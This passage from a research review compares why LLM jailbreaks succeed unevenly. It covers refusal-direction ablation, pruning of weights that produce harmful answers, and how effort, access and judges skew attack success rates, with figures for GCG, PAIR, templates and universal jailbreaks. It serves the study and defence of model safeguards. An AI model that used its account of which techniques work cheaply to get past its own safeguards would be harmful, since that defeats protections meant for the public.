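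More recent evidence comes from *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to rewrite requests from a standard safety benchmark as exercises in literary, theological or bureaucratic interpretation. Each attack was a single fixed message, with no search for better prompts. Across 31 models, the success rate was 3.84% for the original requests and 55.75% for the new benchmark overall. Success rates for the five styles ranged from about 37% to 65%.

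Success rates differed widely between companies. Rewritten requests succeeded 16.7% of the time on Anthropic's models and about 42% of the time on OpenAI's. On models from Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, the success rate was 72.5 percentage points higher for rewritten requests than for the original ones. The tests used the companies' public interfaces, so filters outside the models may explain some of these differences.

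Galisai and colleagues attribute the overall gap to refusals that depend on familiar wording. But each of their prompts also gave the model a complicated analysis task, so competing objectives may have contributed as much as unfamiliar language. The 55.75% includes much milder harms than weapons or cyberattacks, such as advice about elections, which had the highest rate of any category at 69%. These milder harms do not account for the gap, because the rate for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks was 57%. The judges could, however, mark a reply unsafe for engaging positively with a request even if it gave no technical details.

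The difference can be even larger within a single model. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that Moonshot AI's model gave harmful help on 0.3% of direct requests and up to 99.4% under one simple attack.

### Could wider training close the gaps?

The best objection is that developers can add each successful attack to the training data. Fine-tuning on past-tense requests worked, and image classifiers trained against two kinds of noise lost only a few points on each. If new attacks mostly reuse a limited number of tricks, developers who keep adding examples may eventually cover nearly all of them.

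Some recent systems are hard to break. The research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models with jailbreaks meant to reliably get help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attempt, with no universal jailbreak found for under an estimated $14,000. But the leaderboard ranks complete safeguards, so its results don't separate the effect of wider training from that of classifiers.

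Wider training also has drawbacks. The past-tense attack stopped working on GPT-3.5 Turbo only when the model refused more than a fifth of the harmless requests on similar topics. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think more data could improve this trade-off, but a developer would have to manage it again for each new type of example. The number of types also grows as models gain skills, and attackers can adapt to the latest defence, as they did in Nasr and colleagues' tests of 12 published defences.

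Attackers can also combine techniques. Ten techniques allow 1,023 combinations, before counting changes in wording or order. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) argue in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* that training cannot cover them all. In their test of GPT-OSS-20B, combining one technique with others raised its success rate from 14.3% to 71.4%. This is weak evidence, because the rates correspond to one and five of only seven categories of harm. Developers also would not need to train on every combination if a model that learned to resist some of them also resisted the rest.

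On this objection, resistance is often tied to the attacks in the training data, but that need not remain a serious problem. Whether this is right depends on how much each addition to the training data protects against attacks that developers left out. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on past-tense requests protected it against new requests in that tense, but the researchers did not test it against other kinds of attack. Training Llama 2 to recover from a harmful opening reduced the success of a different attack, GCG, by 50% to 70%. If most additions helped that widely, developers would not have to close the gaps one by one, but the view that models learn only particular attacks would then leave out something the attacks have in common.

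## The view that all jailbreaks exploit one shared weakness

If training against one attack also protects a model from a different one, the two attacks probably exploit a common weakness. The shared-weakness view holds that nearly all jailbreaks exploit the same one. On this view, a model has one internal process that turns a harmful request into a refusal, and an optimised suffix, a noisy picture and a persuasive prompt are different ways of stopping it. If this is right, repairing that process would protect the model even against attacks nobody has invented yet.

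### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues gave this view its main evidence in 2024, when they traced refusal to a single direction in a model's activations. To find it, researchers run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, and record the activations at one layer and one position, usually near the end of the prompt. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

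r = (a₁ + … + aₙ) / n − (b₁ + … + bₘ) / m,

where a₁ to aₙ are the activation vectors for the harmful prompts and b₁ to bₘ those for the harmless ones. The calculation needs little data. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, used 32 prompts of each kind.

Researchers remove the direction by subtracting from every activation the part that points along r. When Arditi and colleagues did this to 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, the models stopped refusing harmful requests and kept nearly all their other abilities. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests.

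An attacker who can edit activations already controls the model, so this result says little about the security of a closed chatbot. It matters because ordinary jailbreaks seem to do something similar from outside. Arditi and colleagues found that adversarial suffixes suppress the refusal direction as the model processes the prompt. Ball and colleagues measure the effect as the "suffix push". If a(P) is the activation vector for a request P, and a(P + S) is the vector after the attacker adds suffix S, then

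push = a(P) · r − a(P + S) · r.

A large push means that the suffix has made a harmful request look much more like a harmless one, at least along this direction.

This measurement alone can't show that the push causes the jailbreak. A model that is about to answer a request may have activations typical of harmless prompts, whatever led it to answer. Changing the activations is a better test. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, extracted a vector from a single class of jailbreaks and used it to make other classes less effective, including some with quite different meanings. They also found that effective jailbreaks noticeably weaken the model's internal signal that a prompt is harmful.

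However, a vector can stop jailbreaks simply by making the model refuse more of everything. When Joad and colleagues added refusal directions to models' activations, the models refused more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones. An intervention counts as a repair only if it reduces jailbreaks without this side effect.

### Why similar models fall to the same attacks

Evidence for a shared weakness also comes from comparing models. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, later retitled *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*. They applied 33 jailbreak techniques to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and sampled ten replies to each prompt from every model. A judge scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it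 was. A prompt's strength on a model was its average score over the ten replies, and the prompt succeeded if any reply scored at least 0.5.

The researchers measured how similarly two models represent text by using 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they listed the 100 others with the closest activations in each model, then compared the lists. If G and G′ are the sets of all neighbouring pairs in the two models,

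similarity = |G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|.

If two models share 50 of every 100 neighbours, their similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. Because the prompts are harmless, the measure should not depend on how the models refuse.

Both quantities helped predict transfer. Prompts that were strong on one model tended to succeed on another, and strength predicted success more reliably when the models were similar. No pair of very similar models had poor transfer, although some dissimilar pairs had good transfer. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

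Angell and colleagues then made models more similar on purpose. They trained a source model to imitate a target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, mixing in the source's own refusals of harmful requests so that it would keep refusing them. In the largest change, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours in every 100 to 59. For all three pairs of models tested, jailbreaks that were strong on the source transferred better to the target after this training. GCG suffixes optimised on the retrained source also transferred better.

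They conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent prompts, not only gaps in safety training. The experiment supports part of this, since jailbreaks that worked on the source model became more likely to work on the target, even though the source was given no examples of how the target handles harmful requests. But the added refusals may also have made the source harder to break. In that case, the prompts that still worked on it would be stronger and might transfer better to any model. Comparing transfer to the target with transfer to an unrelated model would separate the two effects.

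A larger problem is that this evidence concerns whether attacks transfer between models, whereas the shared-weakness view concerns whether resistance to one technique carries over to others. Two similar models could have the same 33 separate weaknesses, one for each technique. All 33 attacks would then transfer between the models, yet fixing one weakness would leave the other 32.

### Removing the weights that produce harmful answers

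In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried something closer to a single repair. They looked for the weights a model uses to write harmful answers, set them to zero, and then attacked the model in several ways.

To find the weights, they first disabled each model's refusals and collected its answers to harmful requests. Let L be the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives one of these answers. For a weight w, the effect of setting it to zero is roughly

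change in L ≈ −w × (∂L/∂w).

A large positive change means the harmful answer becomes much less likely without that weight. Orgad and colleagues selected the weights with the largest changes, excluded any that also mattered for ordinary tasks, and set those that remained to zero. They removed at most roughly one weight in 100,000, or about 80,000 of the 8 billion in Llama 3.1 8B.

The table shows average harmfulness before and after pruning. The scores run from 0 to 1 and are higher for more specific, relevant help, so they are not the share of requests on which an attack succeeded. None of these attacks was used to choose which weights to prune.

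| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG suffix | 0.281 → 0.002 | attack ineffective | attack ineffective |
| Translation plus role-play | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
| Base64 encoding | model cannot decode it | 0.139 → 0.016 | 0.112 → 0.027 |
| Many-shot prompt | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |

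The striking result for GCG comes from only one model, Llama. On the two Qwen models, the suffixes made the model agree and then answer about something else, such as Marvel characters or fitness, so pruning had almost no harmfulness to reduce. On Llama, part of the drop in harmfulness may reflect GCG's narrow objective, which is only to make the model begin by agreeing, because the pruned models went back to refusing even when the researchers wrote the start of a harmful answer for them.

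Many-shot prompts, which fill the model's input with invented conversations where the assistant complies, were the main exception. Pruning nearly eliminated their effect on the Qwen models but cut the score by less than half on Llama. With 16 invented exchanges instead of 256, the pruned Llama scored 0.245, slightly worse than the original's 0.218. So pruning could stop GCG almost completely in Llama and still leave it open to many-shot prompts.

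Two further results do suggest a shared mechanism. Removing weights chosen using only one kind of harm, such as malware, also reduced harmful answers on unrelated subjects, such as hate speech. Removing the same number of random weights of similar size changed almost nothing, so the effect depended on which weights the researchers removed.

The mechanism that Orgad and colleagues found produces harmful answers and is different from the one that produces refusals. The weights for the two hardly overlapped, and pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the danger. Even with refusals disabled, the pruned models often produced repetitive or incoherent text instead of usable help. The weights that produce harmful answers are therefore a second possible target for repairing a shared weakness, since attacks that get past refusal in many different ways might still need them.

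Safety training seems to concentrate the ability to produce harmful answers in a small set of weights. Orgad and colleagues pruned the open model OLMo 3 7B at successive stages of training, with refusals disabled. For the same permitted loss in factual knowledge, pruning reduced harmfulness by 38.5% after the model had learned from example answers, and by 94.1% after it had also learned which of two answers people prefer. This difference suggests that safety training changes more than refusals.

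Orgad and colleagues do not present pruning as a usable defence. The pruned models refused harmless requests more often, including ordinary questions about money, and fine-tuning on just 30 harmful examples largely restored their ability to give harmful answers. The researchers tested GCG and several prompt-based techniques, but not altered images or sound, or attacks like PAIR and TAP, in which a language model rewrites whole prompts.

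### New attacks made from old techniques

Dabas and colleagues (2025) looked for what the attacks, rather than the models, have in common. Their paper, *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, argues that new jailbreaks mostly recombine skills from earlier ones. They used language models to extract these skills from 32 jailbreak papers published over two years, then compressed them into a smaller dictionary of basic techniques. Next, they tried to describe the more recent attacks using only skills from the older papers. Combinations of a few older skills described the newer attacks well, and the descriptions improved as the dictionary covered more skills.

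If this view is right, attackers are less inventive than the number of new jailbreaks suggests, and developers could prepare for attacks they have not seen. Dabas and colleagues built a defence on this idea by training models on many combinations of attack skills.

But each technique in a limited set could exploit a different gap in a model's training, and developers would still have to close every gap. The finding therefore fits just as well with the view that safety training teaches a model to resist particular attacks, provided that the training can eventually cover all the basic ones. A dictionary of skills described in words also suits role-play and persuasion much better than optimised tokens or image noise, which follow no technique a person could describe.

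### How one mechanism could fail so unevenly

The shared-weakness view has the most trouble explaining why GPT-4o resisted GCG suffixes almost completely but gave harmful answers to most requests phrased in the past tense. If both attacks target the same mechanism, a model that withstands one would seem likely to withstand the other.

Supporters of the view can answer that some attacks suppress the refusal mechanism more than others. Suppose, as a simplification, that the model refuses whenever a prompt's score along the refusal direction, a(P) · r, is above 5, and that two harmful requests score 9 and 6. An attack that lowers each score by 2 brings them to 7 and 4, so the model answers only the second request. An attack that lowers each score by 5 brings them to 4 and 1, so the model answers both. Attacks on the same mechanism can therefore have very different success rates.

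Ball and colleagues found that GCG suffixes worked on more requests when they pushed the model's activations further away from the refusal direction, which supports this view. Requests that scored lower along that direction without a suffix were also easier to jailbreak. Shifts in other directions mattered less, and their effect varied from model to model.

The same reasoning could explain why defences stay narrow. Training a model against GCG may reduce the effect of strange suffixes but leave the threshold and the refusal direction unchanged. A past-tense request would then work as well as before. This reasoning could also explain why optimised images often fail to transfer between models, since the pixels that suppress refusal would differ from one to another.

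Assuming that each attack applies a fixed push is too simple. It implies that any request broken by a weak attack would also be broken by a stronger one, so trying several attacks would gain nothing over using the strongest. Hong and colleagues' test of ABJAttack on Qwen3-8B contradicts this. The strongest of the four versions succeeded on 61% of requests, so under this assumption all four together should also have succeeded on 61%. They succeeded on 88%, much closer to the figure of about 91% expected if the four results were independent.

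Chance probably explains some of this, because a model can give different replies to the same prompt. But the push must also depend on how an attack and a request combine, because Ball and colleagues found suffixes that failed on the request they were made for but worked on others.

Allowing the push to vary makes the explanation fit better but harder to test. Researchers could explain any pattern of successes and failures with a single mechanism by assigning each attack a suitable push afterwards. To test the explanation, they would have to measure the push from suffixes, persuasive prompts and altered images on the same model before seeing its replies. Equal success rates for equal pushes across all three families would be strong evidence for a shared weakness. Ball and colleagues' suffix experiments cover only the first family.

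### Evidence for more than one refusal mechanism

The original result may also have made refusal look simpler than it is. Joad and colleagues calculated a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusing to help with crime, declining tasks the model cannot do and asking for missing information. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and for some pairs it was close to zero. The directions overlapped far more than random ones would, but they were clearly distinct.

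This is weaker evidence against the shared-weakness view than it might seem. The directions for safety refusals resembled one another more closely than they resembled the directions for other refusals. When the researchers removed the main safety direction, refusals of harmful requests collapsed. Refusals of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond the model's abilities persisted at rates of roughly 30% to 50%, but a jailbreak does not need to overcome those.

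Other findings are harder to reconcile with a single mechanism. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two of them. Wollschläger and colleagues showed in 2025 that whole cones of directions can control refusal, so an attack and a repair might act on different directions. Zhao and colleagues found that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately. A model can still encode a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal.

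If so, jailbreaks can succeed in at least two ways. Some would make a harmful request look harmless to the model, as Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery observed. Others would leave the model's assessment of harm intact but keep it from affecting the response. Better recognition of harm would help only against the first kind.

Researchers also calculate the refusal direction in different ways. Ball and colleagues compare harmful prompts with harmless ones, whereas *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compares prompts that a model refused with those it did not. If harmfulness and refusal are separate, the two calculations may produce directions that combine them in different proportions.

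*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2025) challenges this view most directly. The team trained classifiers on the activations of Gemma 7B to predict which jailbreaks would succeed, and concluded that different attack methods exploit different features of the prompt. The important features were also nonlinear, so no single direction could capture them. The team then used a nonlinear classifier to find changes to the activations that jailbroke the model, which confirmed that these features affect behaviour.

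These results can be compatible with Orgad and colleagues' pruning experiment, because the two studies examine different stages of a jailbreak. Attacks may suppress refusal through different features and then rely on the same weights to produce the harmful answer. A defence that protects refusal would have to address each of those features, while one that blocks the harmful answer might not. Many-shot prompts on Llama 3.1 8B show that either attacks do not fully share the later stage or pruning found only some of the weights involved.

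## The view that the gaps come from effort, access and scoring

The third explanation is that much of the measured gap between attacks comes from unequal tests. Under the first two explanations, a model that stops one attack but falls to another really is better defended against the one it stops.

Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a comparison in which GCG succeeded on 31% of requests to Llama 2 13B and a rival attack on 89%. The rival only varied the sampling settings, but it could draw 392 replies per request, while GCG got one. They then sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each with the randomness turned up, and 83% of the requests drew at least one reply judged harmful. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model with about as many attempts. The two tests used different judges, and some of the requests were hardly harmful (one asked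 for tips on using adult dating apps), so 83% overstates the danger. The result still suggests that much of that jailbreak's apparent strength came from repetition.

### What a limit on attempts leaves out

Giving every attack the same number of queries can be unfair, because a query can mean very different things. One standard GCG step takes more than the 90 queries PAIR is allowed in total. If the tester counts each step as one query instead, GCG gets far more computation per query but can replace at most half of a 20-token suffix in ten steps. Either rule favours attacks that can succeed in a few attempts with little computation each.

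Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measure computing instead. They add up the operations used by the target, the judge and any model that writes prompts, then plot the share of requests on which the attack succeeds against the average computing used per request. Running a model with N parameters over L tokens takes about 2NL arithmetic operations, and calculating the gradients adds about twice as many.

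In this invented example, an attacker makes up to ten attempts on each of 100 requests, and each attempt takes 5 trillion operations. Model A complies with every request on the first attempt. Model B refuses each request nine times and complies on the tenth attempt.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate within ten attempts | 100% | 100% |
| Success rate within nine attempts | 100% | 0% |
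| Computing per broken request | 5 trillion | 50 trillion |

The usual test would report a 100% attack success rate for both models, although an attacker with 500 trillion operations could succeed on all 100 requests against A but only ten against B. Lowering the limit by one attempt would give the two models opposite results. Two attacks on one model can also have equal success rates when one needs ten times as much compute as the other.

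### Ten models compared by computing cost

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested ten open models with GCG, PAIR and an attack that picks at random from eight fixed templates and encodings on each attempt. Every attack had up to ten steps on each of 200 requests, and Llama 3.1 8B judged all the replies. The table shows four of the models, with the compute needed to succeed on half the requests given in trillions of operations.

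| Model | GCG, success | PAIR, success | Templates, success | GCG, cost | Templates, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 99% | 99% | 99% | 20.0 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73% | 97% | 94% | 399.7 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36% | 98% | 86% | not reached | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 67% | 75% | 83% | 189.0 | 24.5 |

The effort needed for GCG rose 20-fold from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest, while the effort needed for the templates rose only 2.8-fold. The researchers conclude that size protects a model against gradient attacks but hardly at all against low-effort templates.

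Part of that difference comes from how compute is counted. The larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each GCG step takes nearly 15 times as much compute, and the total rises even if the attack needs no more steps. For a template attack, the paper's formula assigns most of the compute to the judge, which stays the same size whatever the target. The reported totals don't quite fit that formula, which puts one judge call at about 30 trillion operations, more than the total for most of the template attacks. The success rates are better evidence. GCG's success rate fell by 26 percentage points from the smaller model to the larger one, while the templates' rate fell by five. But GCG had only ten steps here, against 500 in the original paper, so 73% may be far below the rate it would reach with more steps.

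In one part of the study, robustness to the different attacks did change together. Tülu 3 is an open model whose developers published a version from each stage of training. The version trained only on example answers was the hardest of the trained versions to break, with success rates of 31% for GCG, 42% for PAIR and 50% for the templates. All three attacks succeeded much more often on the final version, at 54%, 79% and 90%.

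### Prices and working hours

Other testers measure effort in money or time. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe the method behind FAR.AI's ranking in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,000 random attacks and 500 that an experienced tester put together. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of 72 requests in one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber.

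| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The costs of $58 and $278 are simply the money spent on testing divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The technical report also has a more elaborate estimate, roughly

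cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried × attempts per candidate,

for an attacker who screens each candidate on eight requests, confirms the survivors on about 100, and gains little from near-duplicates. For Grok 4.5, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives a cost of $24 in the cyber area, its cheapest. The elaborate estimate is $206, which makes cyber the most expensive of the four areas where testers broke Grok. The order of the models survives the change of formula, but the order of the areas does not, so the dollar figures are more useful for ranking models than as prices.

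The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound. When none of 1,000 random candidates works, one can be 95% confident that no more than about three in 1,000 would, so an attacker should expect to try at least 333. Testing more candidates without success would raise the bound even if the model stayed the same. The bound also applies only to attacks built from the same 67 blocks. Timm and colleagues left out every attack that adapts to its target, including GCG, because running such searches at this scale would have cost too much.

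Skill mattered more than the number of attempts. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 2%. But the expert did best in nearly the same areas as the random search, so a better attacker mainly made the same weak spots look worse.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before and after release, has used its experts' working time as a rough measure of how hard a model is to jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, Davies (2025) described one model on which the experts needed about five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. A plain success rate would show no difference between the two, because the institute had broken every system it tested. The thirtyfold gap is a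 real property of the safeguards, and Davies attributes it to the effort that companies put into a narrow set of biological requests.

He also compared two models released six months apart. The first took ten minutes to break and the second more than seven hours. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes this as a 40-fold increase in the time needed to break a model for biological misuse. But the testers broke the first model with a public attack they already knew, so the ten minutes don't include the time someone else spent inventing it.

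### When gradient attackers lose their access

Ehghaghi and colleagues simulated a gradient attack on a closed model by making GCG suffixes on Qwen2.5-0.5B and sending them to Qwen3-8B. Success fell from 99% on Qwen2.5-0.5B to 15% on Qwen3-8B, and to 6% on a second set of requests. Success on Qwen3-8B rose over the first few steps and then levelled off, so more computing on Qwen2.5-0.5B did not raise it further.

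A table of results for a closed model would list that 15% next to a PAIR score obtained on the target itself. The researchers did not run GCG directly on Qwen3-8B, so this study does not show how much of the drop comes from lost access. A direct attack on the smaller Qwen3-4B reached 36%.

The order of the attacks can reverse when they have equal access and the test rules are different. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) allowed every attacker white-box access, counted the compute each one used, and gave all the targets the same protective instructions. They also used a filter that rejected prompts with very unusual pairs of tokens, and adapted each attack to get past it. Across ten open models, random token search inside a handwritten template succeeded on an average of 82% of requests, GCG on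 24%, AutoDAN on 19% and PAIR on 13%. In *Risk Under Pressure*, by contrast, PAIR matched or beat GCG on every model.

The two studies used different targets and different models to write PAIR's prompts, and the second gave GCG only ten steps. Any of these differences could have changed how the attacks ranked. A claim that models are more vulnerable to search attacks than to gradient attacks therefore needs to specify the conditions.

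Sampling more replies can also be a better use of computing than a more sophisticated attack. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) compared attacks using equal amounts of computing. Drawing several replies to each prompt produced more harmful answers with less computing than taking a single reply, and was more efficient than AutoDAN's optimisation on every model tested.

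### Judges that favour some attacks

A judge can make two kinds of mistake, and they don't cancel out. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

ASR = tα + f(1 − α).

Suppose two attacks each actually succeed on half the requests. If the judge counts 76% of the first attack's successes (t) and 16% of its failures (f) as successes, it reports a 46% success rate. If those figures are 90% and 30% for the second attack, it reports 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time in both cases, so its overall accuracy does not reveal the 14-point gap.

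Such differences are likely because attacks change the style of the replies. Optimised suffixes can make a model ramble or invent things, and common judges sometimes wrongly score the result as harmful help. In search attacks, the rewritten prompt can also drift away from the original request. *Risk Under Pressure* gave the judge only the rewritten prompt and the reply. One of PAIR's listed successes began as a request about downloading pirated files undetected and ended as a question about sharing open-source software, which the model answered harmlessly. GCG keeps the original request in the prompt, so this flaw inflates its measured success much less.

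Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to err. Timm and colleagues checked their automated scoring against human labels and found that it marked 2.3% of failed attempts as successes. If those errors were independent, a set of 100 harmless replies would have a 90% chance of containing at least one false success. Their leaderboard reduces this risk by requiring an attack to work on most requests in an area. Many other tests count a request as broken after a single flagged reply.

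For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) collected replies that one automated judge had marked as harmful, from five attacks on four open models, and had people label 6,642 of them. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 harmful, although it prints the matching percentages the wrong way round. On a balanced sample of these replies, four other automated judges did little better than chance. They would do better if the sample included plain refusals, which any judge gets right. The result therefore applies to the doubtful replies, which determine how successful an attack appears.

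The errors affected some attacks more than others. Best-of-N sends up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of a request and keeps any reply that the judge flags. On the small model Gemma 3 1B, it had the highest success rate of the attacks compared, but the lowest once the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged replies that were truly harmful. This correction understates the success of attacks that produce several flagged replies to the same request, since only one of those replies has to be truly harmful for the attack to succeed. The researchers recommend collecting more than one flagged reply before counting an attack on a request as successful.

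### Whether a jailbroken model still gives useful help

An attack can get past a model's refusals but leave it too impaired to give useful answers. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, wrapped multiple-choice science questions in 28 jailbreaks and measured how far the scores of five of Anthropic's Claude models fell from their normal level. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its score on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it could reason at length.

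The loss of ability depended heavily on the attack. GCG suffixes caused almost no loss on any model, and role-play and injected instructions lowered the stronger models' ability by less than 10%. Ciphers caused larger losses, mainly because weaker models could not decode them. One cipher that often got past Anthropic's classifiers reduced the model's ability by about a third. A cipher and a suffix with equal success rates would therefore still produce answers of different quality, though the difference shrinks as models improve.

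The suffix experiment used ordinary exam questions that the models had little reason to refuse. It shows that a suffix does not stop a model from thinking clearly, but not that the model will apply that thinking to a harmful request. The result therefore need not conflict with *AdvPrefix*, where most replies to GCG attacks were useless. None of the 28 attacks used images, sound or prompts rewritten by a language model, so the results can't be used to compare all three families.

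Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a low-cost, automated black-box search for text that gets past a classifier, left 92% to 100% of harmful biology exchanges unblocked on three Claude models and reduced the models' test scores by less than 5%. The unblocked percentages are not success rates, because a refusal would also go unblocked. The results are still a reason for caution about the leaderboard's top scores, because Timm and colleagues excluded this and other adaptive attacks.

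### Gaps that remain under equal conditions

Some differences persist when the effort, access and judge stay the same. The table from *Risk Under Pressure* compares Qwen3-4B with Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version with extra safety training. Both models faced the same requests, number of steps and judge. The training reduced PAIR's success from 98% to 75% but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%. On a second set of requests, PAIR's success fell from 96% to 74% and GCG's rose from 28% to 63%.

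A different budget would not remove this reversal, because GCG did better on the safety-trained model at every compute level. Ehghaghi and colleagues note that the extra training used adversarial prompts in natural language, while GCG produces strings unlike any of them. That explains why the training might not have helped against GCG, but not why it made the model more vulnerable. Scoring could also contribute, since the judge may make more mistakes on one model's replies than on the other's, and no human checked the labels. However, the error rates would have to differ greatly to turn 36% into 67%.

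Boreiko and colleagues found another reversal under their common rules. Gemma 7B looked far more robust than Llama 3.1 8B against template search, which succeeded on 45% of requests to Gemma and 96% to Llama. But AutoDAN succeeded on 15% of requests to Gemma and 2% to Llama, and GCG and PAIR also did somewhat better on Gemma. A stronger attack should succeed more often on both models, so differences in strength alone can't explain why the easier model to break changes with the attack.

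Qi, Henderson and colleagues' text attack on MiniGPT-4 did worse than their image attack even though it used far more computing power, so a lack of computing power doesn't explain that gap either.

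## Do models keep their ranking from one attack family to another?

Some attacks succeed more often than others even under equal testing conditions, but this difference need not change which models are safest. If image attacks succeeded twice as often as search attacks on every model, the models would still rank in the same order under both. The ranking matters to anyone choosing a model with results from only one kind of test.

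In the largest studies, models keep roughly the same ranking when results are averaged over many attacks, but the ranking often differs greatly from one attack to another. None of these studies ran a true gradient attack on the leading models, so they mostly compare search attacks, image attacks and other text attacks.

### Ten models under text and image attacks

OpenRT comes closest to a direct test. Wang and colleagues tested 35 of the software's 37 attacks on ten models that accept images, and 26 on ten text-only models. They left out GCG and the optimised picture from Qi, Henderson and colleagues, which both need gradients. The attacks they ran had black-box access only, working from the target's replies without gradients from a surrogate. This restriction probably weakened AutoDAN, which normally scores its prompts with the target's token probabilities and here succeeded on only 2%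 of requests to GPT-5.2.

All the attacks used requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the prompts for attacks that need a helper model. GPT-4o-mini scored each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5, meaning full compliance, counted as a success. Because the requests, helper and judge stayed the same, the results are a fair way to compare models on a given attack, but they are less fair for comparing attacks, which used very different numbers of tokens. Against GPT-5.2, GPTFuzzer used 9.4 million tokens, while several simple attacks used fewer than 200,000.

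Average attack success rates ranged from 13.4% on Claude Haiku 4.5 to 72.5% on DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5.2, at 22.9%, was the only other model below 30%. Wang and colleagues do not give averages by attack family, so the table shows averages calculated from their results for individual attacks. It covers the ten models that accept images. The search column combines the attacks that they class as optimisation, refinement by a language model, or multi-agent. The image attacks include putting the request into a picture, scrambling it, and splitting it between picture and text.

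| Model | Search (14 attacks) | Other text (12 attacks) | Image (9 attacks) | Highest single attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.1% | 6.0% | 19.2% | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.0% | 20.8% | 14.9% | 99% |
| GPT-5.1 | 41.1% | 33.1% | 34.6% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 52.2% | 13.3% | 30.8% | 100% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 54.0% | 29.8% | 35.2% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55.6% | 37.9% | 48.0% | 100% |
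| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 59.6% | 50.9% | 49.9% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 65.7% | 66.7% | 53.1% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.3% | 66.1% | 56.0% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 72.3% | 46.7% | 48.3% | 100% |

The same five models have the five lowest averages in all three groups. Spearman's rank correlation measures the agreement more exactly. If d is the difference between a model's ranks in two lists of n models, then

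ρ = 1 − 6(d₁² + … + dₙ²) / [n(n² − 1)].

Spearman's ρ is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The squared rank differences between the search and image columns add up to 16, so ρ = 1 − 96/990 = 0.90. Llama 4 Scout contributes 9 of that 16, because it ranks last against search attacks but seventh against image attacks.

One of the image attacks, IDEATOR, also works iteratively, so it could inflate the correlation between the two columns. Without it, the correlation is still 0.83. The correlation between the search attacks and the other text attacks is 0.85. The models' order therefore changed about as much between text and image attacks as between the two groups of text attacks.

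The rankings agree mostly on which models are in the top half. Among the five less robust models, the correlation between search and image attacks is only 0.4. Their averages on image attacks are all within eight percentage points of one another, so small changes in the set of attacks could reorder them.

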